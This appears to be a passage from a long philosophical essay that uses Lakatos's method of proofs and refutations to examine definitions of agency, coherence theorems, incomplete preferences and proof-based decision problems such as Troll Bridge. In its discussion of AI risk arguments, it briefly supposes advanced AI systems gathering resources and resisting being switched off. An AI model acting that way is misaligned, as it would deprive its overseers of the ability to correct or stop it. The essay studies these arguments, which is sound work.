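If every verdict is relative to a frame, a defender can answer any counterexample by recommending another frame. This would be easier than monster-barring, which requires a new clause in the definition for each counterexample. In Lakatos's dialogue, Alpha accepted both readings of Kepler's urchin but could still be wrong, because the sum V − E + F is fixed once we choose a reading. Rho's mistake was to choose the reading that gave the result he wanted.

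A relative definition of agency can be refuted in the same way if its defender chooses the frame before seeing the result. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the mouse that always goes right scores 0 for pursuing cheese, even if an observer would prefer to say it was looking for cheese. The bottle cap scores 0 for every goal if it can do only one thing, and the measure gives this result without a special exception for caps.

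Filan's liver is a more awkward case. If it affects his income only through his health, the theorem about nearer and more distant targets guarantees that its score for his health is at least as high as its score for his income. But if keeping him healthy is also the best thing the liver can do for his income, both scores will be high. The better reply is to admit that the measure cannot distinguish the two goals until something makes them diverge, such as the imagined theft from Filan's bank account. One could instead reply that the liver is goal-directed relative to income, but that would protect the measure by accepting whatever result it gives.

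Making agency relative to an observer explains some of the disagreement, because people who differ over the stuck thermostat may be using different targets. Once they agree on the target, a definition must still give the right answer.

### Shah's objection

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised another problem in the comments on *grokking the intentional stance*. He accepts that we call something an agent when we can reliably predict it by attributing beliefs and goals to it. But he says that if this is all agency is, the arguments about AI risk were not about agency.

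Those arguments predict that a system will do something new and disastrous when people deploy it. The usual explanation is that the system is an agent with the wrong goal. On the proposed definition, this means only that attributing a goal to the system has predicted its behaviour well in the situations we have observed. None of those situations involved human extinction, so we still need a reason to expect the method to work in one that does. Shah thinks that reason must come from elsewhere, such as how the system works inside, what kinds of solution its training favours, or trends in earlier systems.

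Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese although it is aware only of looking for something yellow. As long as all the cheese is yellow, "it wants cheese" and "it wants something yellow" predict the same moves, and both score 0.69. If white cheese is then placed on one side and a yellow block on the other, the two descriptions make opposite predictions, and the earlier scores give no reason to prefer either. If the mouse goes to the block every time, its score for cheese is still 0.69, because it now avoids the cheese perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that would make this score negative, and they warn that a goal that predicts behaviour well in one range of situations may not do so in another.

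The essay's author replied that we could also require the description to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Building such a description would take assumptions about the system's internals and training, and these would explain why the intentional stance works for that system. The stance would still tell us what we mean by "agent". Shah agreed with all of this. The definition still works as an account of what the word means, but anyone who uses it in an argument about risk has to explain separately why the stance works for the system in question.

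The explanation is not obvious. In an earlier post, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah considered systems that search for the action that scores best by some standard. Most of these seem goal-directed, but a program that searches for actions beginning with the letter A does not, and many people are goal-directed without searching this way.

### Giving up a single definition

One way to find the missing ingredient is to start from the arguments about risk and ask which property they require. The researcher Adam Shimi called this the backward approach to goal-directedness, as opposed to a forward approach that starts from intuitions, and he eventually abandoned it. He had examined Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems with almost any goal would try to improve themselves and become more rational. As far as Shimi could see, the argument required only that a goal-directed system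 try to get better at achieving its goals. But this was the idea he was hoping to define, so he had to go back to his intuitions.

In Lakatos's terms, Shimi was looking for a proof-generated concept, but the proof had too little detail to generate one. Each step of Cauchy's proof could fail in a definite way, but a step consisting only of the claim that goal-directed systems try to achieve their goals has no details to examine.

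Richard Ngo, another researcher, replied that it was a mistake to look for a fundamental property. He argued that we shouldn't expect a formal definition of agency any more than one of tables, democracy or knowledge. He recommended treating agency as a loose cluster of traits and asking which ones are most useful to include and how they interact. Each trait could then be analyzed the same way. He would start with AI systems that would be dangerous in a way that intuitively involves agency, and work out what kinds of thinking they would have in common, such as making long-term plans. Researchers could then look for the traits that add a lot of danger but little ability, and try to train systems without them.

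This is a milder surrender than Gamma's, because Ngo gives up only the single definition and keeps the parts for study. His comparison with tables is slightly misleading, because nobody tries to prove anything about tables in general. Mathematicians did not agree on what a polyhedron was either, but Cauchy's proof still gave them an exact condition for one theorem. Similarly, researchers can give an exact definition of a single trait when an argument or experiment needs one, as Bush and colleagues did with planning.

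Shimi agreed that the distinction between forward and backward did not hold up, but still expected there to be a core notion of goal-directedness that people could adapt to different uses. He pointed to the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who starts from a core idea and adjusts it to a particular problem, even if the result looks odd compared with ordinary language. Another participant worried that testing definitions against intuitions would rule out some that work well in arguments about risk. Shimi replied that he would be happy with a definition that conflicted with some of the intuitions, as long as it worked in those arguments.

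Someone can give up a single definition of agency and still hold that agency is real. A reader of *agency is not a natural kind* objected that, on the philosopher W. V. Quine's view, a concept that is useful in science is as natural a kind as many others in biology. A standard strict enough to exclude agency might exclude those other concepts too.

### Anomalies as clues

*We are confused about agency* defends pluralism about the field as a whole. On this view, agency is like life, which takes many forms that share some principles and limits but work by different mechanisms. The paper states with about 65 per cent confidence that "confused" is the wrong word for our state of knowledge, and suggests that researchers instead name particular confusions, such as what it would mean for one system to reliably let another correct it.

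A critic answered that the field already has a paradigm, expected utility maximisation, in which an agent chooses the action whose results are best on average by its own standards. The critic takes the clearest of this paradigm's anomalies as clues to a much better paradigm. Before Einstein, physicists could also have pointed to many successful equations that used the concepts of space and time, but they would have been wrong to conclude that nothing fundamental was missing.

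The author replied that expected utility maximisation works well for ideal agents, but that there is no reason to expect an equally clean theory of agents with limited computing power, and that different theories may suit different aspects of agency. The author added that Einstein was working on a definite problem, the fact that the speed of light is the same for observers in relative motion. A third participant argued that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear, just as new theories in physics include older ones as special cases. The author agreed that any clean theory would have to meet this condition, but did not accept the condition as evidence that such a theory exists.

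The history of polyhedra gives some support to both sides. Zeta's formula for glued solids covers the picture frame and includes Euler's formula as a special case, so this anomaly did lead to a more general theory. But each further kind of anomaly needed its own extension, and Gamma found the results trivial.

Anomalies alone don't show which of these to expect for agency. A repair made for one anomaly would support the critic if it also dealt with others that nobody had in mind, as the Teacher's condition of simplicity did. If each anomaly continues to need its own repair, the pluralist's position looks better. Another commenter cautioned against concluding too early that no deeper theory is coming. After Linnaeus, biologists could put every species in a category, and they might well have thought that their subject already had all its basic concepts.

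## The twitching robot and the agent with incomplete preferences

The critic of pluralism called expected utility maximisation the field's paradigm. Many people in AI safety have held that a capable agent must behave as an expected utility maximiser or else choose options when better ones were available. If they are right, we can learn something about all capable agents without relying on intuitions about whether a thermostat is an agent.

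A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and the expected utility of a gamble is the average of these numbers weighted by probability. If winning a match is worth 10, losing it 0 and staying at home 4, an even chance of winning has an expected utility of 5, so an agent that maximises expected utility plays. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility theory is the prevailing account of how to pursue one's ends rationally, although goods that people can't compare are one of the main challenges to it.

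John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. *Completeness* means that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. *Independence* means that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options doesn't change which of them the agent prefers. *Continuity* means that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it likes some gamble between X and Z more than Y, and another less than Y.

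The usual reason given for satisfying the axioms is that an agent who violates them can lose money for nothing. Yudkowsky's example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, ending up $150 poorer. This is called a money pump. No utility function over cities fits these choices, since San Jose would need a higher number than San Francisco, Berkeley a higher one than San Jose, and San Francisco a higher one than Berkeley. The traveller's strategy is *dominated*, meaning that another available strategy (staying at home) is better in some respect the traveller cares about and worse in none.

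Yudkowsky argued that if optimisation were strong enough to remove obvious waste of this kind, we could not predict any such violation in the resulting agents. Others then inferred that advanced AI systems will look goal-directed, gather resources and resist being switched off.

### A utility function for twitching

Shah objected to the step from maximising utility to having goals. Imagine a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let h be everything the robot has observed and done so far and a its next action, and define

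U(h, a) = 1 if the robot's own policy is to do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

If the robot runs for ten steps and twitches at every one, it scores 10. If it stopped once to pick something up, it would score 9. The robot therefore maximises U, although it isn't pursuing anything. No one can pump money out of it either, because it has no preferences to exploit. The same method gives a utility function for any behaviour, much as Hanson had said that we can explain any behaviour as optimising something.

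The recipe needs a small correction, suggested by a researcher who had helped publish an earlier version of it. Suppose the robot's battery lasts ten steps, but using one of them to plug itself in would give it a thousand more. By the formula above, a robot that plugged itself in once and otherwise twitched would score 1,009, so twitching alone would no longer be best. The correction is to stop giving points once the robot first departs from the policy. Shah had assumed a robot that never stops, and he accepted the correction.

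Another reader worried that a twitching robot might seize resources in order to go on twitching. Shah agreed that a robot *trying* to twitch as much as possible could be dangerous, but said his robot could be just a random number generator wired to some motors. A robot that was trying to twitch would plug itself in to keep running, and this one would not. If it breaks down, we can still describe it as maximizing utility by choosing a utility function that gives the highest value to breaking down at that moment.

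In Lakatos's terms, the twitching robot is a local counterexample. It refutes one lemma in the argument that capable AI systems will have goals, namely that whatever maximises a utility function has goals in the ordinary sense. It doesn't show that such systems will lack goals, and it doesn't affect von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Shah agreed that nobody would build a highly capable twitching robot, but pointed out that this is a fact about what people build and doesn't follow from the axioms.

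### Restricting what utility can depend on

*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) examines the obvious repair, which is to stop the utility function from depending on the whole history. If utility can depend on the whole history, the traveller may simply like round trips, and paying $150 for one is no mistake. The trip is incoherent only if utility depends on the state of the world at a single moment. Yudkowsky must therefore have had something like this narrower kind of utility function in mind, but no theorem requires an agent to have such preferences.

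Ngo also showed that the restriction excludes some ordinary goals. An author may want somebody to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No single moment has to contain the evidence of success, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. A musician may want to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. The restriction resembles Beta's retreat to convex polyhedra, which excluded the counterexamples along with many solids that were not counterexamples.

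Taken literally, the restriction doesn't even cover the traveller, who comes home a little older and with memories of Berkeley, and so isn't in quite the same state as before the journey. To call both states "being in San Francisco", we have to decide which differences matter, and the axioms don't specify that. Ngo therefore recommended giving up formal coherence as a predictor of behaviour and using Shah's openly subjective notion of goal-directedness instead. This is surrender, though he later added that he had lost confidence in his two definitions but stood by the broad argument.

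Allowing only simple utility functions doesn't exclude the robot either, since "one point per twitch until it does something else" is very simple.

In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, John Wentworth and David Lorell prove a result under a narrower restriction. Their agent moves through a series of states without any element of chance, and only the final state has value. Suppose there are three rooms, A, B and C, each reachable from the others in one step, and an agent that always stays where it is. If its policy is the best one, staying in A means that A is worth at least as much as B, and staying in B means that B is worth at least as much as A. The same reasoning applies to C. The policy is therefore best only if all three rooms are equally good, in which case every other policy is just as good. In general, the policies that are best only when all final states are equally good are exactly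 those whose choices contradict one another in a chain linking all the final states.

A robot whose twitching leaves the world unchanged is an agent of this kind if it could have done something else. The theorem therefore distinguishes the robot from an agent with preferences about where it ends up. But to apply the theorem, we must know what the robot would do from various starting points. If we saw only one run, which began and ended in room A, we could still say that the robot wanted to be there.

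This is lemma-incorporation. Shah's construction awards a point at every step, and Wentworth and Lorell make the absence of such rewards an explicit condition, noting that any policy can be optimal without it. The condition also leads to a new result, that a system which makes contradictory choices of this sort and still maximises something must mainly be pursuing short-range aims. They compare this to an electric field, which can take any form if charges can be put anywhere, but only certain forms in the empty space away from the charges. They also admit that the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in. The theorem doesn't cover the author's thousand-year goal either, but it doesn't imply that the goal is unreasonable.

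We then need a reason to expect AI systems to care about final outcomes. Yudkowsky gave one in a later exchange. He argued that training that grades results will, like evolution, penalise strategies that go around in circles, so a preference for circular trades would not survive it. Another researcher replied that this supplies the missing half of the argument, which is that outcomes matter to the agent. The other half is about what follows if they do, and Shah had denied only that this second half was enough on its own.

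The same researcher imagined a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market who don't care about winning, but want the prices to show funny numbers such as 69 and 666. They would pass up easy profits. Someone replied that these pupils would soon run out of money and leave the market to consistent traders. They probably would, but this is a result of selection rather than coherence. The market removes people who lose money, just as training removes systems that get poor results.

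By this stage the two sides mainly disagreed about whether the phrase "coherence arguments" had always included the part about training. Pi and the other pupils quarrelled similarly over who had changed the meaning of "polyhedron". AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* defends a more modest claim, that coherence can make goal-directed behaviour more probable without ruling out other behaviour, so the twitching robot is not a counterexample to it.

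### The egg, the album and the missing preference

Shah's robot maximises utility but has no goals. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley described the reverse case, an agent that has preferences and avoids waste but does not maximise utility.

An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. Someone offered two pots of ten dollars each is probably indifferent, and adding a dollar to one pot will settle the choice. If an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not create one, and in that case the agent has a preferential gap. The completeness axiom forbids such gaps, and no utility function can represent this one. If having no preference meant having equal utility, the album would have the same utility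 as the egg alone and as the egg with a dollar. The egg would then have the same utility with or without the dollar, although the agent prefers to have the dollar.

An agent with a gap in its preferences appears to be open to a money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, and knows that two offers are coming.

| Step | Choice | What its preferences allow | What Thornley's rule adds |
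|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the egg and the dollar, or swap both for the album | Either | Nothing, since it has not turned anything down |
| 2 | If it swapped: keep the album, or swap it for the egg alone | Either | Keep the album |

An agent that swaps twice ends up with the egg alone, when it could have had the egg and the dollar. But its preferences didn't require it to swap, whereas the traveller preferred each new city enough to pay for it. Under Thornley's rule, an agent never chooses something worse than an option it has already turned down. At step 2, the agent has turned down the egg with the dollar, so it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This is consistent with its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg alone to the album.

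Thornley proves that following the rule doesn't require a sacrifice even in more complicated cases, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A in order to choose later between B and C. It would not have done so if both were worse than A. Now suppose the rule forbids B, because B is worse than A, and leaves only C, which the agent likes less than B. Then C is also worse than A, so the agent would not have turned down A in the first place. The same reasoning works for longer series of choices.

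Thornley also reviewed the theorems cited to support the claim that agents must maximise expected utility or pursue dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has nothing to do with dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem connects undominated policies with expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but his arguments for the axioms other than completeness assume completeness.

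Completeness was thus a hidden lemma. Mathematicians who pictured only ordinary solids didn't notice that Cauchy's proof assumed that a diagonal cuts a face in two. Similarly, someone who pictures agents as always ranking their options won't notice that the argument assumes they do.

Shah replied that there are coherence theorems, and gave one. Suppose an agent has a price for switching from any world to any other, and no round trip leaves it with less money. Then if it would pay to switch from world A to world B and from B to C, it would not switch from C back to A for free. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but it only rules out cycles like the traveller's and doesn't show that the agent maximises utility. Shah himself pointed out that it assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every switch. He thought people had already made this objection in other words, and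 that a description of a theorem in English need not list every assumption. That is a fair point about English, but the album example shows that this assumption is worth listing.

### Would the agent fill in its own gaps?

Wentworth once argued that a system with incomplete preferences need not be wasteful, and offered markets as an example. He later changed his mind and explained why, with Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*. Their argument tries to show that agents have a reason to acquire complete preferences, rather than assuming that they already have them.

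In the example, two friends share a pizza and agree to change the topping only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities for three of the toppings are as follows.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the others. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They could do better by signing a contract in advance that requires each to give up his veto sometimes, with the probabilities set so that they get anchovy as often as before.

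Suppose that without the contract they end up with mushroom 30 per cent of the time, anchovy 30 per cent and pepperoni 40 per cent. The contract moves ten percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, so the figures become 20, 30 and 50. David's average utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and John's from 2.1 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever a system has a gap between one option and each of two others, and prefers one of those two to the other. A system without such gaps already behaves as a utility maximiser. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because the system has an incentive to complete them.

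Wentworth and Lorell present this as an informal argument and list its weak points. The friends must agree about which offers are likely. They are also short-sighted when they trade, since they ignore later offers, but far-sighted when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this combination would make sense if a designer, evolution or a training process chose a short-sighted agent's preferences beforehand.

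Thornley replied that the loss comes from the friends' veto, not from the gap in their preferences. A far-sighted agent could follow a broader rule and never make one series of trades if another available series ends in something it prefers. If the friends have mushroom and know they will be offered pepperoni only if they accept anchovy first, they would accept both trades without any contract. If they are too short-sighted to foresee the second offer, they won't notice the loss and so will have no reason to change their preferences.

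Wentworth answered that even far-sighted agents seldom know which offers they will get. Thornley's solution was to treat the first trade as a gamble. If there is a 60 per cent chance that pepperoni will be offered after anchovy, giving up mushroom is worth 2.2 on average to John and 2.4 to David. Both prefer this to keeping mushroom, so they should accept the trade. If the chance is 40 per cent, the trade is worth 2.6 to David but only 1.8 to John, who would rather keep mushroom. The pair then has no preference between trading and keeping mushroom, and neither choice is dominated.

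Sami Petersen formalized this side of the argument in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He adapted a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which starts from the view that rationality does not require complete preferences. Petersen's agent compares whole plans, keeps those that are acceptable now, and discards any that another of the kept plans dominated at an earlier stage. Its preferences must contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. He proved that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, first for cases in which it knows everything that will happen and then for cases involving chance. He also proved that a similar rule without the clause about earlier stages can fail.

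Another worry is that the agent will fill the gaps in its preferences by making choices. Once it has given up the egg for the album, it must act as if it preferred the album to the egg alone. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay and water. After the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. He proved a limit on how far preferences can fill in for agents that meet options they had never considered, so some gaps always remain.

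One critic objected that the agent merely fills in all its missing preferences at the start, when it picks its plan. The critic is right that a single run may look just like the behaviour of an agent with complete preferences. But we can tell the two apart by restarting the agent many times, first with a choice between the egg and the album and then with a dollar added to the egg. Once the dollar is added, an indifferent agent will always take the egg, while an agent that has a preference gap and chooses arbitrarily will still sometimes take the album. The difference matters in practice to Thornley because he hopes to build AI systems that lack a preference about whether someone presses their shutdown button, and they must still lack it when other things at stake change slightly.

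### Whether completeness belongs to the meaning of "agent"

Some replies to the twitching robot and to Thornley's agent treat the missing assumption as a condition, while others treat it as part of what an agent is. Omohundro begins his argument about AI drives by stating that an artificial intelligence, by definition, has goals that it tries to accomplish, which excludes the robot. He wrote before Shah described the robot, so this wasn't monster-barring, but his argument can't give us a reason to expect goals in systems that we call intelligent on other grounds. The two-part version of the argument is better because it makes caring about outcomes a separate premise, which we can test by looking at how developers train their systems.

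The toy theorem has an explicit condition about final outcomes but assumes completeness only implicitly. Suppose the only final states are an egg with a dollar, the egg alone and the album. From one starting point the agent can get the egg with the dollar or the album, and it takes the album. From another it can get the album or the egg alone, and it takes the egg. From a third it can get the egg with or without the dollar, and it takes the dollar too. These choices are all optimal only if the three outcomes are equally valuable, so under the theorem this agent falls in the same class as the twitching robot. Yet the agent has never taken something when it preferred an alternative. The assumption that each final state has a single value rules out incomplete preferences like this agent's from the start.

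Wentworth and Lorell defend this by arguing that coherence concerns *revealed* preferences, those that show in choices, and that any system has these whatever other preferences it may have. That makes completeness true by definition. A gap in preferences does show in choices, as the experiment with the extra dollar would reveal, but their method records it as a contradiction. In *Why Not Subagents?* they try to establish completeness instead, and they give conditions about foresight and shared beliefs under which we can expect it. This second approach is more informative, even though Thornley and Petersen have shown that the argument doesn't cover every capable agent.

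Gustafsson argues that rationality requires completeness, not that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. Someone who takes this view could reject Thornley's rule by arguing that a rational agent should ignore options that are no longer available. On this argument, the egg with the dollar is gone at step 2, so it shouldn't affect whether the agent keeps the album. But an agent that ignores that option may lose a dollar, a loss it would avoid by remembering the option. It would be odd to defend completeness by pointing to a loss and then forbid the agent to avoid the loss in the easiest way.

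Making completeness part of the meaning of "agent" would also exclude most of the agents we know. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, even as a standard for ideal reasoners. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that gaps in preferences are very common in ordinary life, yet under the standard theory people who have them count as irrational and get no advice. Someone who is torn between two careers, and would still be torn if one paid slightly more, would not count as an agent, though most of us would say they had a decision to make.

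## Agents that reason by proof: the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge

The arguments about money pumps assume that an agent knows what each of its options leads to. Knowing this is harder for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Suppose the agent is a computer program running inside a larger program, its universe, and can read the source code of both. Nothing happens at random, so the agent will take exactly one action. To choose well, it must still ask what would happen if it took a different one, even though it is logically impossible for the same program to act differently on the same input. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such impossible suppositions counterpossibles. They knew of no method for evaluating them that decision theory could use.

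### Choosing by proof

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, defined a rational agent for this situation, building on ideas he had worked out with Vladimir Nesov. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express and prove facts about computer programs. For each available action a, it looks for a proof of a statement of the form

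if I take action a, I get utility u,

and it then takes the action with the highest u. An oracle tells it whether any given statement has a proof, so the search always ends. No real computer could have such an oracle, but the aim was to say what the best choice is, not to build anything.

The definition is attractive because nobody has to tell the agent where in the universe it is or what depends on it. Suppose the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Because the copy runs the same program, the agent can prove that it gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. An agent that treated the copy's choice as fixed would defect.

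The problem comes from how PA treats "if". In PA, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So once the agent has proved that it will not take some action, it can prove that the action would lead to any outcome. In Slepnev's example, the statement "if the agent takes this action, Santa appears" is true of every action the agent doesn't take. Researchers call such statements spurious counterfactuals.

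### Löb's theorem and the five-and-ten problem

In the simplest universe of this kind, the agent can take either 5 dollars or 10 dollars, and keeps what it takes. This is clear from the source code, but an agent of the kind just described may still take the 5 because of Martin Löb's theorem about what PA can prove about itself.

If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then the implication "if PA proves S, then S" holds for every statement S. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this implication only for those S that it can also prove. The review Inference traces the theorem to a question from the logician Leon Henkin about a sentence constructed to be true exactly if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, that sentence is provable.

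The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose PA proves "if S is provable, then S", and add "S is false" to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that S is not provable in PA. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "S is false" leads to a contradiction exactly when PA proves S. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system is inconsistent, so PA proves S.

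*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how this leads the agent to take the 5. The agent checks the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order and stops at the first one for which a proof exists. Suppose the first payoff it checks is 5 for taking the 5 and 0 for taking the 10. The agent can reason about its own code as follows.

1. Suppose PA proves that I take the 5.
2. Then PA proves that I don't take the 10.
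3. So PA also proves "if I take the 10, I get 0", because the "if" part is false.
4. I find this proof before I get to the real payoff, because I check 0 first.
5. I compare 5 with 0 and take the 5.

PA therefore proves that if PA proves the agent takes the 5, then the agent takes the 5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the 5, and since PA is sound, the agent does take it.

None of these steps is a mistake in logic. "If I take the 10, I get 0" is true because the agent doesn't take the 10, and it doesn't take the 10 because it has proved this statement. Benson-Tilsen proved that the choice of such an agent depends only on the real payoffs and on the payoff it checks first for each action. If it had first checked whether taking the 10 yields 10, it would have taken the 10. This is over-inclusion, since the definition of a rational agent fits a program that takes 5 dollars instead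 of 10 because of the order in which it checks payoffs.

### The chicken rule

As a remedy, Nesov added a step before all the others. The agent checks, for each action, whether PA proves that it will not take that action. If so, it takes the action immediately. Slepnev calls this "playing chicken with the universe" and made it the first step of his definition.

Suppose PA proved "if I take the 10, I get 0". PA also proves "if I take the 10, I get 10", directly from the source code, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take the 10. But the agent takes the 10 at once if it finds a proof that it doesn't, so PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, this can't happen, so the agent finds only the real payoffs and takes the 10. The same rule makes the earlier argument fail after its second step.

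Benson-Tilsen found an argument for the chicken rule, which looks like a clause written to exclude one embarrassing case. He proved that if we know only which actions and payoffs are possible, the only search orders that guarantee the best result are those in which the agent checks the highest possible payoff first for every action. This is the chicken rule in another form, because any proof that the agent avoids an action is also a proof that the action pays the maximum, so the agent would take that action or another that seemed just as good.

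The rule is therefore a proof-generated condition, but the proof applies only to agents that use PA's "if" to work out what would happen, and it doesn't show that they should. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which an agent uses a search with the rule built in to assess a different program. The program can output High, Med or Low, which are worth 3, 2 and 1, but it always outputs Low. PA proves that the program doesn't output Med, so it also proves that if the program outputs Med, the result is worth 3. If the search tries Med before High, it returns Med as the best option. The rule works only when an agent assesses itself, because the agent can't make another program take an action that PA proves the program won't take.

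Benson-Tilsen had his own doubts about the rule. It seems to work by having the agent sabotage its knowledge of itself, and he didn't know whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule.

### The troll under the bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski describes a problem in which this kind of reasoning works against the agent. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a river, either by a bridge or by wading. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a "dumb reason", which in the first version means that PA, the logic the agent relies on, is inconsistent.

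| What happens | Utility |
|---|---|
| The agent crosses and PA is consistent | +10 |
| The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent | −10 |
| The agent wades through the stream | 0 |

Almost all mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. The agent crosses only if it has a proof that crossing gives 10, or at least 0, and it reasons like this.

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10.
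2. Suppose that I cross anyway.
3. Then PA must also prove that crossing gives 10 or 0, because I cross only if I have such a proof.
4. Crossing can't have two different payoffs, so PA proves that I don't cross.
5. But PA can also retrace my search and prove that I do cross, so PA is inconsistent.
6. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.

The agent has shown that if PA proves that crossing gives −10, then crossing gives −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing gives −10, so the agent wades.

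Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up. He doesn't object to the wading, since by Gödel's result the agent can't prove that PA is consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent ought to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and its only reason for being sure is that it accepts this argument.

In a second version, the certainty leads to a mistake. The agent assigns probabilities to statements, giving 0 to anything that PA refutes, and takes the action with the higher expected utility. Because it can't calculate the expected utility of an action that has probability 0, it has a chicken rule that makes it take any such action at once. The troll blows up the bridge if this rule makes the agent cross. If the agent thought there was a 1 per cent chance of that, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and it should cross. But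 if PA proved that crossing gives −10, the agent would expect −10 from crossing, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem again, PA proves that crossing gives −10. The agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion reduced its utility by only a millionth of a unit.

Experience may not help either. Demski says that an agent using logical induction, a method of improving probabilities for mathematical statements over time, could cross safely for years, collecting 10 each time, and then one day find the proof and stop. One reader wondered whether Löb's theorem applies to agents that can search only a limited number of proofs. In reply, Demski cited Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which proves a version of the theorem for limited searches, though Demski thought some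 further assumptions would be necessary. The paper uses this version to show that programs able to write proofs about one another can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Demski calls the result a catch-22. Spurious proofs can lead agents without the chicken rule to reject good actions, and adding the rule allows the troll to cause the same mistake.

### Is it right to refuse?

Some readers defended the agent. In one reader's paraphrase, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so the bridge would blow up. On this view, Troll Bridge is not a counterexample. This defence is a form of monster-adjustment because it keeps the definition unchanged and reinterprets the agent's behaviour as sensible.

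Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so the move must be bad. He is treating the move as evidence about his own ability when he should be working out where it leads. Demski's critic replied that this reasoning can be sensible for someone whose skill varies from day to day. Demski conceded this for cases where the player has an independent reason to think the move is a sign of poor play. But he still held that it is crazy to think a move is foolish only because one would play badly after it, while expecting to play badly only because the move is foolish.

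The concession helps the agent that acts only on proof more than the agent that weighs probabilities. The first can't prove that crossing is safe, so it has a reason to avoid the bridge whatever it thinks of the troll. The second could take a calculated risk without such a proof, and it is certain of disaster only because of the circular argument.

### Fair problems

Others say the problem is unfair because the troll punishes the agent for how it thinks. This is exception-barring, since it restricts the claim that such agents choose well to problems without trolls. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) relies on a similar restriction for its own theory and gives the most developed argument for it.

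Much of their argument concerns Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has put in the million if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, so the agent should take both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already inside them. Functional decision theory (FDT) has the agent ask which output of its own decision procedure would have the best results. The predictor has an accurate model of that procedure, so the agent takes only the opaque box. On average, taking one box yields $990,000 and taking both yields $11,000. Slepnev's agent also takes one box, because it can prove from the universe's code what each choice pays.

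Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no theory does best in every problem. A mind reader might give a million dollars only to people who follow some rival theory, or only to people who *would* take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They therefore claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. Both of the mind reader's schemes are unfair, because the first rewards people for the theory they follow and the second for what they would do in a different problem.

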